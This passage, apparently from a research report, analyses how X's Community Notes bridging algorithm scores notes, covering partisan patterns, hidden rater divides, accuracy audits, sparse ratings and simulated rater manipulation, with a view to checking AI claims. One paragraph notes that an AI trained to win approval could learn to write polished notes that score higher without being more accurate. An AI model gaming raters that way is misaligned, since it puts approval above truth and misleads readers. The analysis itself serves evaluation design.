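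Contributors wrote as many notes on hard claims as on easier ones. The notes on hard claims received fewer "helpful" ratings, but the number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters skip difficult notes and seldom oppose them. Notes on hard claims also cited slightly fewer sources, so lower quality may explain some of the drop in "helpful" ratings. Each post had only two survey judges, who often disagreed about difficulty. Such noise usually makes an effect look smaller, so the real effect of difficulty may be larger than measured.

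This gap may matter more than the political one when raters check AI claims. A plausible error in a technical answer is hard to check, and it may not provoke the partisan objections that would attract raters.

### Which party's posts receive notes

In the United States, notes now appear more often on posts from the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined posts that were still online and came from accounts with an estimated political leaning. They found that right-leaning accounts had written 42 percent of the posts on which users requested a note, 58 percent of those with a proposed note and 69 percent of those with a displayed one. Early in the program, most notes were on posts by people who leaned liberal, according to research cited by Mohammadi and colleagues.

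The gap could arise because right-leaning accounts post more misleading claims, because contributors look harder for them, or because left-leaning authors delete more of their posts once a note appears. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show that the score favors notes from one side. In the United States, 15.0 percent of notes by left-leaning contributors and 15.4 percent of notes by right-leaning contributors became public.

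Contributors favor their own side when they choose what to write. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71 percent of notes were on the author's own side, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Only 9.4 percent of raters with a strong political position were authors whose notes consistently stayed near the center.

Notes seem more likely to be shown publicly when they cite sources that people with the author's politics don't usually cite. Notes citing a professional fact-check were shown 26.9 percent of the time when the author leaned right and 17.6 percent when the author leaned left. Right-leaning contributors may cite fact-checks when the evidence is especially clear, or raters may find a fact-check more convincing when a right-leaning contributor cites it.

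### When raters split on something else

In the table, notes on Israel and Gaza divide left-leaning and right-leaning raters less than notes on elections do, but X shows them less often. Raters may be divided along a dimension that the model doesn't include.

Andreou and Sirivianos hid 2 percent of the ratings and predicted them using zero to three lines. The typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, adding a second line did not improve the predictions. The real data therefore contain a second divide and at most a faint third.

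In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the second divide belongs to the raters or merely reflects the subjects they rate. They removed all the notes that their keywords assigned to COVID or Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from eight other subjects, and used those positions to predict ratings on the two missing subjects. For COVID notes, placing raters on one line reduced the error from 0.384 to 0.335, and adding a second line reduced it to 0.271. The second line also helped more than the first on Ukraine. Raters evidently bring the same outlook to quite different subjects.

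The researchers interpret the second line as trust in institutions because COVID and Ukraine notes lie farthest along it. The evidence for this interpretation is much weaker than the evidence that the line exists. The researchers did not directly measure anyone's trust, and the second line in the COVID and Ukraine test only weakly matched the one in the full data. Some of the divide may be regional or linguistic, since X's grouping of raters by region, country or language explains about 7 percent of it.

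A note can appear despite a sharp split among raters if the model has no line for that split. Take the same 40 raters as in the earlier example, but suppose that the 30 and the 10 differ in whether they trust health agencies, and that each group is half left and half right. The note cites a health agency, and as before, 27 of the 30 approve and one of the 10 does. If 14 of the 20 people on the left and 14 of the 20 on the right say "helpful", a model with only a left-right line detects no division. The intercept is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53, and the note can appear. When the same votes split along the left-right line, the intercept was 0.33 and the note stayed hidden.

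On any divide that the model leaves out, the score works like a vote count, and the larger group can outvote the smaller one. If the two groups were equal in size, the note's overall approval would be 50 percent and its intercept 0.33, the same score the model would give a note that half of every group liked.

The real data mostly show notes failing in this way. Andreou and Sirivianos examined notes that barely divided left from right and had at least 100 ratings. X showed 71.5 percent of the notes with the smallest split on the second line and 11.7 percent of those with the largest. A model with two lines also gave the divisive notes low intercepts, so adding a line would not by itself get them published under the present rule. The second line would reveal that one group strongly supports these notes, which the single line records as weak general appeal.

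### What more lines or more models would cost

Once a system tracks two divides, its designer must decide what counts as agreement. Requiring support across both is stricter than the present rule and would leave more subjects without notes. Accepting support across either one would show more notes, including some that a whole political camp rejects. For AI claims about medicine or science, the stricter rule would give people who distrust experts a near-veto. But a rule that ignored those people would lose the trust that bridging is meant to earn.

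Either choice needs more ratings. The median note in the 2026 data had 37. Two lines create four combinations of viewpoint, so 37 ratings spread evenly would give each combination about nine. A third line would reduce that to fewer than five. Real ratings aren't spread evenly, so many notes would have no raters in one of the combinations. According to its documentation, X keeps one line because of the risk of overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

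X uses separate models for countries, languages and topics, so the line can represent a different disagreement in each model, and Japanese raters need not be sorted by an American one. But each model still has only one line and uses only some of the ratings. If a note on vaccines divides people both by party and by trust in doctors, the single line in a vaccine model can't fully represent both divisions.

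Small language communities may not have enough ratings for a model of their own. Andreou and Sirivianos found 1,921 notes in Greek script, with a median of 19 ratings. X showed 7.8 percent of them, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.7 percent, so most of the shortfall came from a lack of raters. X's group models had not decided any of the published Greek notes. Recruiting Greek-speaking raters would address the cause, whereas lowering the threshold would make it easier for a small organized group to publish the notes it wanted.

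A language community can also do unusually well. Indicator (2025) reported that contributors writing in Japanese were far more likely than the global average to have their notes rated helpful, and that their numbers grew while the program shrank overall.

### How a designer would notice trouble

The clearest sign that the model may be missing a division among raters is a large number of notes with many, mostly favorable ratings from both camps but no verdict. If adding a second axis of disagreement to the model improves its predictions for these notes, the raters are probably divided over something the first axis doesn't capture. A designer should count these notes separately from notes that few people have rated and from notes that only one camp has rated.

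The designer should check coverage separately, comparing subjects and languages among notes with similar numbers of ratings. If the gap in coverage closes in this comparison, as it did for Greek, the system needs more raters. If it remains, the designer should have outside evaluators judge a sample of the undecided notes to find out whether the rule is blocking good notes or contributors are writing poor ones.

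Requests for notes can reveal subjects on which nobody has managed to publish one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that a note eventually appeared on 17.1 percent of posts for which at least five users had requested one. A designer could track this rate for posts about elections, wars and health, and compare it with the rate for posts about scams.

Success rates can hide all of this. R Street's main measure divides the notes that won helpful status by the notes that received any verdict, and human-written notes score 68.5 percent on it. The calculation excludes notes behind the FIRM_REJECT gate, so a system could score very well while showing almost no notes about an election.

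X publishes its ratings, so outside researchers can run these checks, but it keeps only the latest release available. Between June and July 2026, the usable data shrank from 212.9 million ratings to 55.7 million, and Andreou and Sirivianos could no longer download the file behind their main results. Anyone building a similar system should archive every release, because researchers can detect a gradual loss of coverage on one subject only by comparing new data with earlier data.

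## Whether notes that win agreement are accurate

Raters on Community Notes judge whether a note is helpful, and accuracy is only part of that. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list of reasons a rater can tick. Raters can mark a note helpful because it is clearly written, cites good sources, addresses the post directly, adds important context or uses neutral language. They can reject a note for "incorrect information", but the list has no option for rating one helpful simply because it is true.

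Most rejections have little to do with accuracy. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined the ratings of 7,944 notes that called a post misleading, all on posts that X users had asked Grok to verify. Raters ticked "note not needed" on 54 percent of their "not helpful" ratings and "incorrect" on 29 percent. So a true note can fail because people think the post didn't need one. A high score means that people in both camps liked the note, but it takes evidence from outside the ratings to show whether they liked it because it was right.

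### What outside judges have found

The most favorable evidence comes from a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA by Allen, Ayers and colleagues at the University of California San Diego. According to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the team searched 45,783 notes from the year beginning December 12, 2022, and found 657 about COVID-19 vaccination. Evaluators working with an infectious disease physician and a virologist then judged a random sample of 205 notes (the sample size is from CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). They rated 97.5 percent entirely accurate (about 200 notes), 2 percent partially accurate (about 4) and 0.5 percent inaccurate (about 1). "Partially accurate" meant that the note dealt with conclusions scientists still debate.

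The pool's size implies that it held only displayed notes. Wack and Warren count about 365,000 notes written in 2023, and the pool's 45,783 notes are about an eighth of that, close to the share that usually wins helpful status. The study has no sample of hidden notes for comparison, so it can't show that bridging selected the accurate ones. Nearly all notes about vaccines may have been accurate, including those that raters never approved.

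The subject also made a good result more likely. Half of the notes were about supposed side effects of the vaccines, and more than a third were about conspiracy theories. One of the researchers said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation." A contributor correcting such claims can usually find a peer-reviewed study or a major news report, and 93 percent of the notes cited sources that the evaluators considered at least moderately credible. Contributors writing about a disputed military strike or a politician's motives often have no such source to cite. The sample ends more than a year before X opened the program to AI note writers.

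CIDRAP reports that the evaluators agreed on accuracy 96 percent of the time before they resolved their differences. Because almost every verdict was "accurate," two judges who assigned the three verdicts at random, in the proportions the study found, would agree almost as often, about 95 percent of the time.

Wack and Warren's data allow a rougher check across many subjects. Their sample contains 29,294 posts that X users asked Grok about in early 2026. By October, 968 of these posts had a displayed note. Grok had given a clear true-or-false verdict on about 800 of the 968 and had judged 152 of them true, while the displayed notes called them misleading. The researchers used another AI model, Claude, to classify the 171 notes on those 152 posts. Ninety-eight said the central claim was false, which directly contradicts Grok. Another 64 did not dispute the central claim but criticized its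 framing, missing context, an outdated fact or a minor detail. Grok and a displayed note therefore contradicted each other on at most 98 of about 800 posts, or 12 percent.

Some of those contradictions are probably Grok's mistakes. When Perplexity, a separate AI search service, judged a sample of posts, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts. Nobody checked Claude's classification of the notes by hand. Grok copying the notes explains little of the agreement between them, because only 55 of the 968 posts had a displayed note before the first user asked Grok. But Grok judged the posts rather than the notes, and a note can be right that a post is false while giving a wrong explanation. Based on this comparison, the notes' error rate could be close to zero or somewhat above a tenth.

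Even if the displayed notes are accurate, readers can't reliably judge a post by its lack of a note. Of the posts that Grok judged false, 7 percent had a displayed note. X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, although they make up about a fifth of all the notes contributors write. If an AI system's claims were checked under the same rule, a reader could not tell a claim that raters had found sound from one that nobody had examined.

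Other studies measure how far posts spread, which, like the persuasion measured in Twitter's surveys, is different from whether notes are accurate. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, found that posts spread less widely and less deeply once a note appeared. According to Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Chuai and colleagues estimated an average 61 percent reduction in spread in one study but found no effect on engagement in another, which examined the program's roll-out. Timing may explain much of the difference. Other research in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that reposts fell by nearly half after a note appeared, but that notes took 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80 percent of its audience. Halving the remaining spread would cut the total by only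 about a tenth.

### Errors that all camps share

A wrong note can score well because no term in the scoring model represents whether the note is true. Anything that raises a note's ratings in both camps raises its intercept, whether the cause is accuracy, an attractive style or a mistake both camps make.

A note might have an intercept of 0.30, again assuming two equally weighted camps, μ at 0.17 and no penalties. In that case, 47 percent of each camp calls the note helpful. Its author then rewrites it in more fluent prose without changing any facts, and the average rating rises by 0.15 in both camps. The intercept rises to 0.45, above the 0.40 threshold, so X shows the note. The note is exactly as accurate as before, so if it contained an error, X now shows that error because the prose is more fluent.

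The result would be different if the camps had reacted differently to the new wording:

| Effect of the new wording | Average rating, camp +1 | Average rating, camp −1 | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.30 | No |
| Pleases one camp, annoys the other | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.30 | No |
| Pleases one camp only | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.375 | No |
| Pleases both camps | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.45 | Yes |

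Bridging works well against partisan errors because opposite reactions from the two camps cancel. The intercept rises by the full gain when both camps share it, and by half when only one camp responds. Restoring the penalties changes the example only slightly, since the wording would then have to add a little more than 0.16 to get the note shown.

Recruiting more raters reduces the variation due to chance but not the 15-point gain from wording. Chance typically moves a note's approval rate by 3 or 4 percentage points with 200 raters, and by about 1 with 2,000. Correcting for lenience doesn't remove the gain either, because lenience captures a person's readiness to approve notes in general. If every note were equally fluent, μ would absorb most of the gain, but notes that are more polished than the rest have an advantage, and an AI trained to win approval could learn to write them.

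Style is only one source of shared error. Both camps may trust a news report that turns out to be wrong, or hold the same misconception about how a drug works. Wojcik and colleagues warned that large groups might rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. Bridging guards against this only when the camps disagree about that belief.

Removing unreliable raters can make inaccurate notes harder to catch. In the pilot, the final fit kept only people whose early ratings had matched the provisional verdicts at least 66 percent of the time. A pharmacologist who rejects notes that repeat a common misconception will fail to match the verdicts whenever those notes are popular. If the pharmacologist rates few notes on other subjects, the algorithm may discard the ratings that could have exposed the error.

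### Sources and polish in health notes

Wu and colleagues looked for approved notes that their cited sources don't support. They collected 30,791 English-language notes on health written up to August 2025, and from these they selected 634 with helpful status and 634 with not-helpful status, all with usable links. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to check whether at least one cited source contained information that helps a reader evaluate the post and, if so, whether the note represented its sources without distortion.

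Of the 634 notes that raters had approved, 566 passed the first test and 477 (75 percent) passed both, compared with 44 percent of rejected notes. Raters' verdicts therefore help predict whether a note is well sourced, but a quarter of the approved notes failed. One of these was attached to a post claiming that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90 percent of vaccinated people. The note linked to an Association page about heart disease in general, which didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

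Two experts reviewed the 89 approved notes that cited relevant sources but misrepresented them. They found claims the sources didn't support, facts the notes distorted or presented selectively, and conclusions broader than the evidence allowed. Wu and colleagues infer that voters often favor fluent writing over factual rigor.

The failures are evidence of a weakness, but the explanation is a guess, since the study didn't measure fluency. Raters may have known that a note was right and approved it without opening the link. The note about the Heart Association may well have been correct to reject the post's claim, even though its source didn't prove the point. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which emotional notes received lower helpfulness ratings than neutral ones. This fits the idea that style affects ratings, but emotional notes may also be less accurate.

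The tests may also have failed some sound notes. GPT-4.1 read only one passage from each linked page, about 512 tokens (a few hundred words) long, which the researchers' software selected as the most similar to the post. If the sentence supporting the note was elsewhere on the page, the model could not count it. Three graduate students reviewed 100 of the model's decisions on each test and accepted all but one. However, they saw the same passages, along with the model's reasoning, so they were unlikely to catch this kind of error.

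The 75 percent in this study and the 97.5 percent in the vaccine study can both be right, because Allen and colleagues had experts judge whether the notes were accurate, while Wu and colleagues tested whether notes were faithful to their own sources. A true statement with an irrelevant link passes the first test and fails the second. The second test matters for a system that checks AI claims, because a rater without specialist knowledge can verify a claim only by following its sources. Wu and colleagues propose applying the tests in order, so that a note has to cite relevant evidence and represent it correctly before anyone considers whether it is helpful. This would prevent a note with a bad source from being rated helpful because it is well written.

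### Reliance on professional fact-checkers

If raters often take sources on trust, a note's accuracy depends on the sources available to its author. Borenstein and colleagues measured how often notes cite professional fact-checks. They examined 664,000 English-language notes written between January 2021 and January 2025, excluding notes that defended a post and notes about advertising, spam or phishing. Seven percent of notes with helpful status cited a fact-checker, compared with 1 percent of notes with not-helpful status.

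Citations to fact-checkers are most common in notes about the claims that are hardest to research. Borenstein and colleagues assembled about 8,000 approved notes, half of which cited a fact-checker, and used GPT-4 to identify those about a conspiracy theory or other broad narrative. It classified 44 percent of the notes with a fact-check this way, and 22 percent of the others. GPT-4 performed well but not perfectly on 100 notes that two of the researchers had labeled themselves.

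Raters evidently disagree about how far to trust fact-checkers. In a separate sample of 20,000 heavily rated notes, those citing a fact-checker scored higher on average. Raters were more likely to tick "good sources" for these notes, but also more likely to tick "sources missing or unreliable."

Borenstein and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that contributors can't produce high-quality notes independently of professional fact-checking. Ninety-three percent of approved notes cite no fact-checker, and a count of links can't show what a contributor would have cited without the fact-check. However, the count misses contributors who read a fact-check and then link to the document it uncovered.

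A weaker conclusion is well supported. If fact-checking organizations shrink, for instance because platforms such as Meta stop paying them, notes about elaborate health or election conspiracies will suffer, though notes about misdated videos hardly will. Someone has to spend days tracing a conspiracy claim before a volunteer can refute it in two sentences. AI note writers that search the web would also have fewer fact-checks to draw on. With fewer organizations doing the original work, more notes would repeat any mistake that one of them made, and bridging lets this kind of shared error through.

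### How to audit accuracy

To test whether agreement predicts accuracy, a designer needs experts to judge a random sample of notes without seeing the ratings. The sample should include hidden notes as well as displayed ones. Suppose a system has 10,000 notes and displays 1,000, of which 970 are accurate. An audit of displayed notes alone would show 97 percent accuracy. If half of the 9,000 hidden notes are also accurate, the system hides 4,500 of its 5,470 accurate notes, or 82 percent. The designer should sample rejected notes separately from undecided ones and weight the results by the size of each group.

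The experts shouldn't know a note's status or whether a person or an AI wrote it. They also need specific questions, because separate answers would distinguish a false note from a true one with a bad link. The evaluation form in *GitSearch* (2026), a study of AI-generated notes, covers whether the information is correct and whether the sources exist, directly support the note and are credible. It also covers whether the note is relevant to the post and includes all necessary context.

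At least two experts should judge each note, because professionals disagree more than the vaccine study suggests. Wack and Warren cite research in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain, and agreed 59.3 percent of the time. The audit should report such disagreements separately. If the designer settles them by majority vote, some notes will appear to be wrong when the evidence is only unclear.

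Detecting changes in a low error rate takes large samples. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that the error rate among displayed notes has doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the designer would need about 1,100 notes from before the change and another 1,100 from after it. A sample of 205 is enough to rule out a very high error rate, but it is too small to detect a gradual decline in accuracy and far too small to compare accuracy across ten subjects.

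A small experiment could test the fluency explanation. Researchers would take notes that experts had already checked for accuracy and write a plain and a polished version of each, with the same facts and links. They would then randomly assign raters to see one version or the other, without publishing either. The difference in ratings would show how much wording affects a note's score. Including some notes with known errors would show whether polish also makes raters less likely to notice mistakes.

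Professional fact-checkers want a larger role than this. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 of them, many of whom favored a combined system. The researchers propose that volunteers handle simple claims and professionals investigate complex or high-stakes ones. The interviewees have an obvious interest in the outcome, but this division of labor matches Borenstein and colleagues' findings on where notes already depend on professional work. But it would also bring back the distrusted expert verdict that bridging was meant to replace.

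An audit largely avoids that drawback because the experts don't decide which notes appear. The designer can publish the sampled notes with the experts' reasons so that skeptics can check them. The designer can also use the results to adjust the rules. If displayed notes on some subject are no more accurate than hidden ones, agreement isn't selecting for accuracy, and notes on that subject should have to pass a source check before they appear.

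## Getting a decision from too few ratings

Experts can audit only a sample of notes, so volunteers have to judge the rest, and many notes never get enough ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the notes still undecided in June 2026 had fewer than 10 ratings. In practice, a note needs about 10 ratings to reach helpful status and about 5 to reach not-helpful status, so those notes had almost no chance of appearing, however good they were. The other 46 percent had at least 10 ratings, so a shortage of raters is at most part of why they were undecided.

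### How many notes appear, and how late

Between January 2021 and January 2025, X showed 8.3 percent of all proposed notes and left 87.7 percent undecided, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. The notes it showed took 26 hours on average to appear. Only 13.55 percent of posts with a proposed note got a helpful one.

Recent display rates are higher, though they cover different sets of notes. X displayed 10.85 percent of the notes in the data that Andreou and Sirivianos took from its June 2026 release. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) followed notes on 1,597 posts from November 2025 through January 2026. X showed 18.0 percent of the human-written notes and 13.1 percent of those from the researchers' AI writer. Users had flagged all of these posts as possibly misleading, so the posts probably drew more raters than most. Meta's rate was lower. In September 2025, Engadget's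 *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* quoted a Meta executive as saying the company had published 6 percent of more than 15,000 notes.

*The trust consensus paradox*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found a median lag of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. Some of that time passes before there is anything to rate, and extra raters can't shorten that part. In June 2026, the typical post was about 10 hours old when it entered the smallest feed that X offers AI writers, which holds the posts with the strongest demand for a note. Posts entered the largest feed at about 3 hours old.

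Ratings are also spread very unevenly. The post with the most notes in the 2021–2025 data was Donald Trump's August 2023 mugshot, which attracted 90 notes, none of them displayed. Posts with many notes usually have plenty of ratings. The curve fitted by Mohammadi and colleagues implies about 46 ratings for a post with one note and about 2,500 for a post with ten, or 250 per note. Disagreement is therefore a likelier general explanation for undecided notes on these posts than their suggestion that competing notes may split the raters' attention. Ratings are scarcer on posts that few people see and for notes that arrive late. Two-thirds of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study came before the AI note on the same post, and the median human note collected 51 ratings to the AI note's 22.

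The shortage may also reduce the number of volunteers. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which first-time contributors were 5 percent more likely to stay if X published their note.

### Why a few ratings produce a low score

The scoring model's penalty on large intercepts pulls every note's score toward zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose a note has n ratings, divided equally between two opposed camps. Subtract from each rating whatever general readiness to approve, the rater's lenience and shared viewpoint can explain, and call the average remainder m. With the other numbers held fixed, the model chooses the intercept i that minimizes

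n(m − i)² + k·i²

where k is the effective strength of the penalty. The answer is

i = n·m / (n + k)

The penalty therefore works like adding k raters whose unexplained approval is zero. If m is 0.5 and k is 5 (an illustrative value), a note with 10 ratings gets an intercept of 0.33, below the 0.40 that X requires, while a note with 40 ratings and the same average opinion gets 0.44.

With μ at 0.17 as before, the number of ratings a note needs depends heavily on how well people like it:

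| Approval in both camps | Unexplained approval (m) | Ratings needed to pass 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 5 |
| 77% | 0.60 | 11 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 21 |
| 62% | 0.45 | 41 |
| 57% | 0.40 | No number is enough |

Rejecting a note takes fewer ratings because the cutoff is close to zero. The pilot used −0.08, and X's released scoring code uses −0.05 for notes that don't divide the camps. Five unanimous "not helpful" ratings would give a note a score of −0.085, below both cutoffs.

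All this assumes that the model applies the penalty once per note. If it applied the penalty once per rating, the penalty would grow as fast as the evidence, and 10 ratings would give the same score as 10,000. Wojcik and colleagues' published formula can be read either way. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) write it with one penalty per note in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, and Li and Bakker also describe a fixed penalty that matters less as ratings accumulate. Under this reading, notes A and B from the two-camp example keep their verdicts, with intercepts of about 0.25 and 0.42 when k is 5.

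k is less certain, because it depends on how the software scales errors against penalties. If the software adds up the squared errors, k equals the published weight of 0.15, and five ratings give 97 percent of m. If it averages the errors over all ratings and the penalties over all notes, k is 0.15 times the average number of ratings per note, or about 2.6 in the pilot data. The practical minimum of 10 ratings suggests an even larger k. With k at 10, a note that everyone likes would need exactly 10 ratings to pass, although X's other checks may also raise the minimum.

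Li and Bakker recalculated scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, which left about 8 ratings per note instead of 37. The share of human notes that qualified for display fell from 18.0 to 1.9 percent, and the share of AI notes from 13.1 to 2.4 percent. Average scores fell much less, from 0.24 to 0.18 for human notes and from 0.25 to 0.21 for AI notes. Shrinkage would produce this pattern because it lowers the highest scores most, but the smaller dataset also makes the estimates of raters' positions less certain.

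### When one side does not turn up

More ratings don't help much if they all come from one camp, because the model attributes most of their approval to shared viewpoint. With k at 5 for the intercept and 1 for the factor, a note that 20 raters at +1 all call helpful has an intercept of 0.13. With 2,000 such raters, the intercept would be only 0.14.

Now suppose one person at −1 also rates the note that has 20 ratings as helpful. The intercept rises to just under 0.40. A second such rating raises it to 0.51, and X could show the note. If those two people had rated it not helpful, the intercept would have been 0.23. The decision depends almost entirely on two people, who may not be typical of their camp. Most real raters are closer to the middle than this, so each one has a smaller effect.

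Goyal and colleagues point out that the model places people with few ratings near zero, so they count as neutral until more ratings show which way they lean. In the example, four raters at zero who liked the note would raise its intercept to 0.41, even if all four really belonged to the +1 camp. Partly for this reason, Community Notes requires a newcomer to make 10 ratings before any of them can count.

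People also choose what to rate, and those who rate a note may differ from the rest of their camp. Suppose 70 percent of one camp and 60 percent of the other would approve a note if everyone rated it. Its unexplained approval would be 0.48, enough to pass eventually. But if objectors in the second camp are three times as likely to rate as supporters, only 33 percent of that camp's ratings will be favorable. The note's unexplained approval would then drop to 0.35, and more ratings in the same proportions would not get it shown. The system would need ratings from the people who stayed silent.

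### Choosing who rates

X already steers raters toward undecided notes. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab, visible only to contributors, with 10 posts whose notes need ratings. Contributors also receive notifications about such notes. The aim is to bring people with different perspectives to each note. This fits the arithmetic above, because one rating from a camp that hasn't yet rated a note can count for more than many from the camp that has.

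Volunteers tire of notifications, so it matters which notes get them first. According to Miller and colleagues, X gives priority to notes by "top writers", whose past notes have done well. Only 3.5 percent of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified. This directs attention to notes likely to succeed, but newcomers who write good notes wait longer for the ratings that would help them qualify.

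A designer could instead assign notes to raters at random, as courts do with jurors. This prevents the people most excited about a note from deciding the outcome, provided that most assigned raters respond. A small random panel can still be lopsided. If one active rater in five belongs to the smaller camp, a panel of ten will include nobody from that camp about 11 percent of the time, and at most one person 38 percent of the time. Drawing five raters from each camp fixes this, but each member of the smaller camp must do four times as much work as each member of the larger one. Assigned raters may also know nothing about the subject, and volunteers on X can decline to rate any note.

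Assigning ten raters to every note would waste many of their ratings. Collecting a few ratings from each camp, then asking for more only where they could change the outcome, would take fewer ratings. For example, no more are needed once both camps have clearly rejected a note, but if a note has five approvals from one camp and none from the other, the next raters should come from the second camp.

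Another option is to let more people rate. In the September 2025 test that Engadget reported, Meta let anyone rate a note, apparently with a thumbs up or down. This could produce ratings quickly, but most of the new raters would have no rating history. A model like X's would have to either ignore them or count them as neutral. Counting them as neutral risks treating agreement within one camp as agreement across camps.

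### Getting more from the ratings that exist

Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings carry more information about quality. Their model estimates an extra number, ρ, for each rater, which measures how strongly that person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes once lenience and viewpoint are removed. Everyone starts with a ρ of 1, which reproduces the existing model. When the model shrinks a note's score, ten raters with a ρ of 1.5 count as 22.5 ordinary ratings, and ten with a ρ of 0.5 count as only 2.5. With k at 5, shrinkage would take 18 percent off the score of a note rated by the first group and 67 percent off the score of one rated by the second.

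They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. On heavily rated notes, the weighted model needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. The more obvious scheme of giving extra weight to predictable raters would have backfired, because strong partisans are among the most predictable.

"Accuracy" here means how close an early score comes to the score a note gets from many ratings, not whether the note is true. Raters also get their weights from how well they agree with the crowd's estimate of quality, so an expert who regularly rejects popular errors would lose influence, much as the pharmacologist did under X's own filter. The test used heavily rated notes, where researchers can check an early score against a later one, so the gain on obscure notes is unknown.

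Li and colleagues suggest reusing a note that raters have already approved when the same claim appears in another post. One set of ratings could then serve hundreds of posts, and the correction could appear within minutes. Reuse seems fairly safe for an identical copy of a misdated video, but a paraphrase is harder because a joke or a quotation may repeat the claim without endorsing it. Li and colleagues warn that attaching notes to posts that people don't think need them could badly damage trust. They ask whether AI should be allowed to edit a reused note, and whether users should be able to reject the match separately from the note. It would be sensible to require separate ratings of the match, since people could judge it without checking the evidence again. Reuse also copies mistakes, so if the original note is withdrawn, every copy should be too.

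The last resort is to predict the missing ratings. Software can use a note's text and absent raters' past ratings to estimate how they would judge it, as a simulated jury does when training an AI writer. These predictions add no new human judgment, and they are least reliable on new kinds of claims, where a human check is most useful. Using them to decide which notes raters should review is safer than counting them as ratings.

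The Community Writer uses a model to predict which posts will end up with a helpful note, and skips the others to save ratings. It also deletes some of its weaker notes early. In its largest feed, the model passed only 17.1 percent of posts, and it dropped about a quarter of the posts on which people had written a successful note. The model tends to drop posts with low visibility because too few people will rate notes on them, so the largest AI writer is unlikely to check a false claim that circulates in a small community.

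### Hiding a good note or showing a bad one

The remaining remedy is to accept weaker evidence by lowering the threshold or reducing the penalty. This takes up no one's time, but the system then shows more bad notes along with the good ones.

Suppose 80 percent of both camps would like a good note and 50 percent would like a mediocre one. Each note gets its ratings from random raters, half from each camp, and has to score above 0.40. Chance then produces these errors:

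| Rule | Mediocre note shown | Good note hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ratings, no penalty | 38% | 3% |
| 10 ratings, k = 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 40 ratings, no penalty | 21% | Under 1% |
| 40 ratings, k = 5 | 8% | Under 1% |

With 10 ratings, the penalty keeps most mediocre notes from being shown, but also hides a third of the good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common good notes are. If 100 of 1,000 notes are good and the rest mediocre, the system shows 97 good notes and about 340 mediocre ones without the penalty, and 68 good notes and about 50 mediocre ones with it. Collecting 40 ratings instead of 10 lets the system show nearly all the good notes even with the penalty, but takes four times as much of the volunteers' time.

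Wojcik and colleagues were cautious because of the risk that bad notes posed to "our community and reputation", in a passage quoted by *Community Notes by X*, an online explanation of the algorithm. That caution was reasonable for a new program that nobody yet had reason to trust, and it still is for a note that accuses a named person of a crime or contradicts sound medical advice. X can withdraw such a note, but people may already have acted on it or shared screenshots.

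Hiding a good note does more harm when a false claim is spreading fast and readers have no other warning. ISD found that notes struggled to keep pace with false claims during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. A correct note about an evacuation route is of little use if it appears a day late. In such a situation, a designer could reasonably accept a lower threshold for showing notes if the resulting error would be harmless, such as showing a note that is accurate but unnecessary.

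With AI claims, the balance also depends on what happens when raters reach no verdict. If the system shows an AI's claim unless raters attach a warning, too few ratings will let errors through. If it withholds the claim until raters approve it, too few ratings will block true claims, and lowering the approval threshold would release more false ones. Anyone adapting the method has to choose between these defaults before copying X's thresholds.

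A designer can measure both errors by taking old notes that now have at least 100 ratings, recalculating their scores from the first 10, and counting how many verdicts would have been different in each direction. Doing this separately for each subject would show for which subjects 10 ratings are enough. Notes with 100 ratings are on popular posts, though, so the designer should also pay for extra ratings on a random sample of neglected notes and repeat the comparison on those.

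## Protecting the score from biased and coordinated raters

When ten ratings can decide whether the public sees a note, a few biased or dishonest raters can change the outcome. The harm they do is usually hard to measure in real data, because nobody knows which raters were sincere or how good each note was. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead simulated raters and notes with known characteristics, ran X's open-source algorithm on the simulated ratings and counted its mistakes.

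### Errors when every rater is honest

The simulation calculates the chance that a rater calls a note helpful from the scoring model's equation, using true values for each note and rater instead of estimates. A note deserves to appear if its true helpfulness is above 0.40 and its true viewpoint is between −0.5 and +0.5, the same limits X applies to its estimates.

The researchers define the suppression rate as the share of helpful notes left unpublished, and the pollution rate as the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In their first test, 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. Suppression was 1.3 percent and pollution was 7.0 percent, so the algorithm works well when it has nearly complete information.

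The main tests were closer to conditions on X. They used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1,839,726 ratings, less than 1 percent of the possible total, distributed as unevenly as real ratings. Suppression was now above 40 percent in every comparison, according to the results section, and above 80 percent when raters differed widely in lenience.

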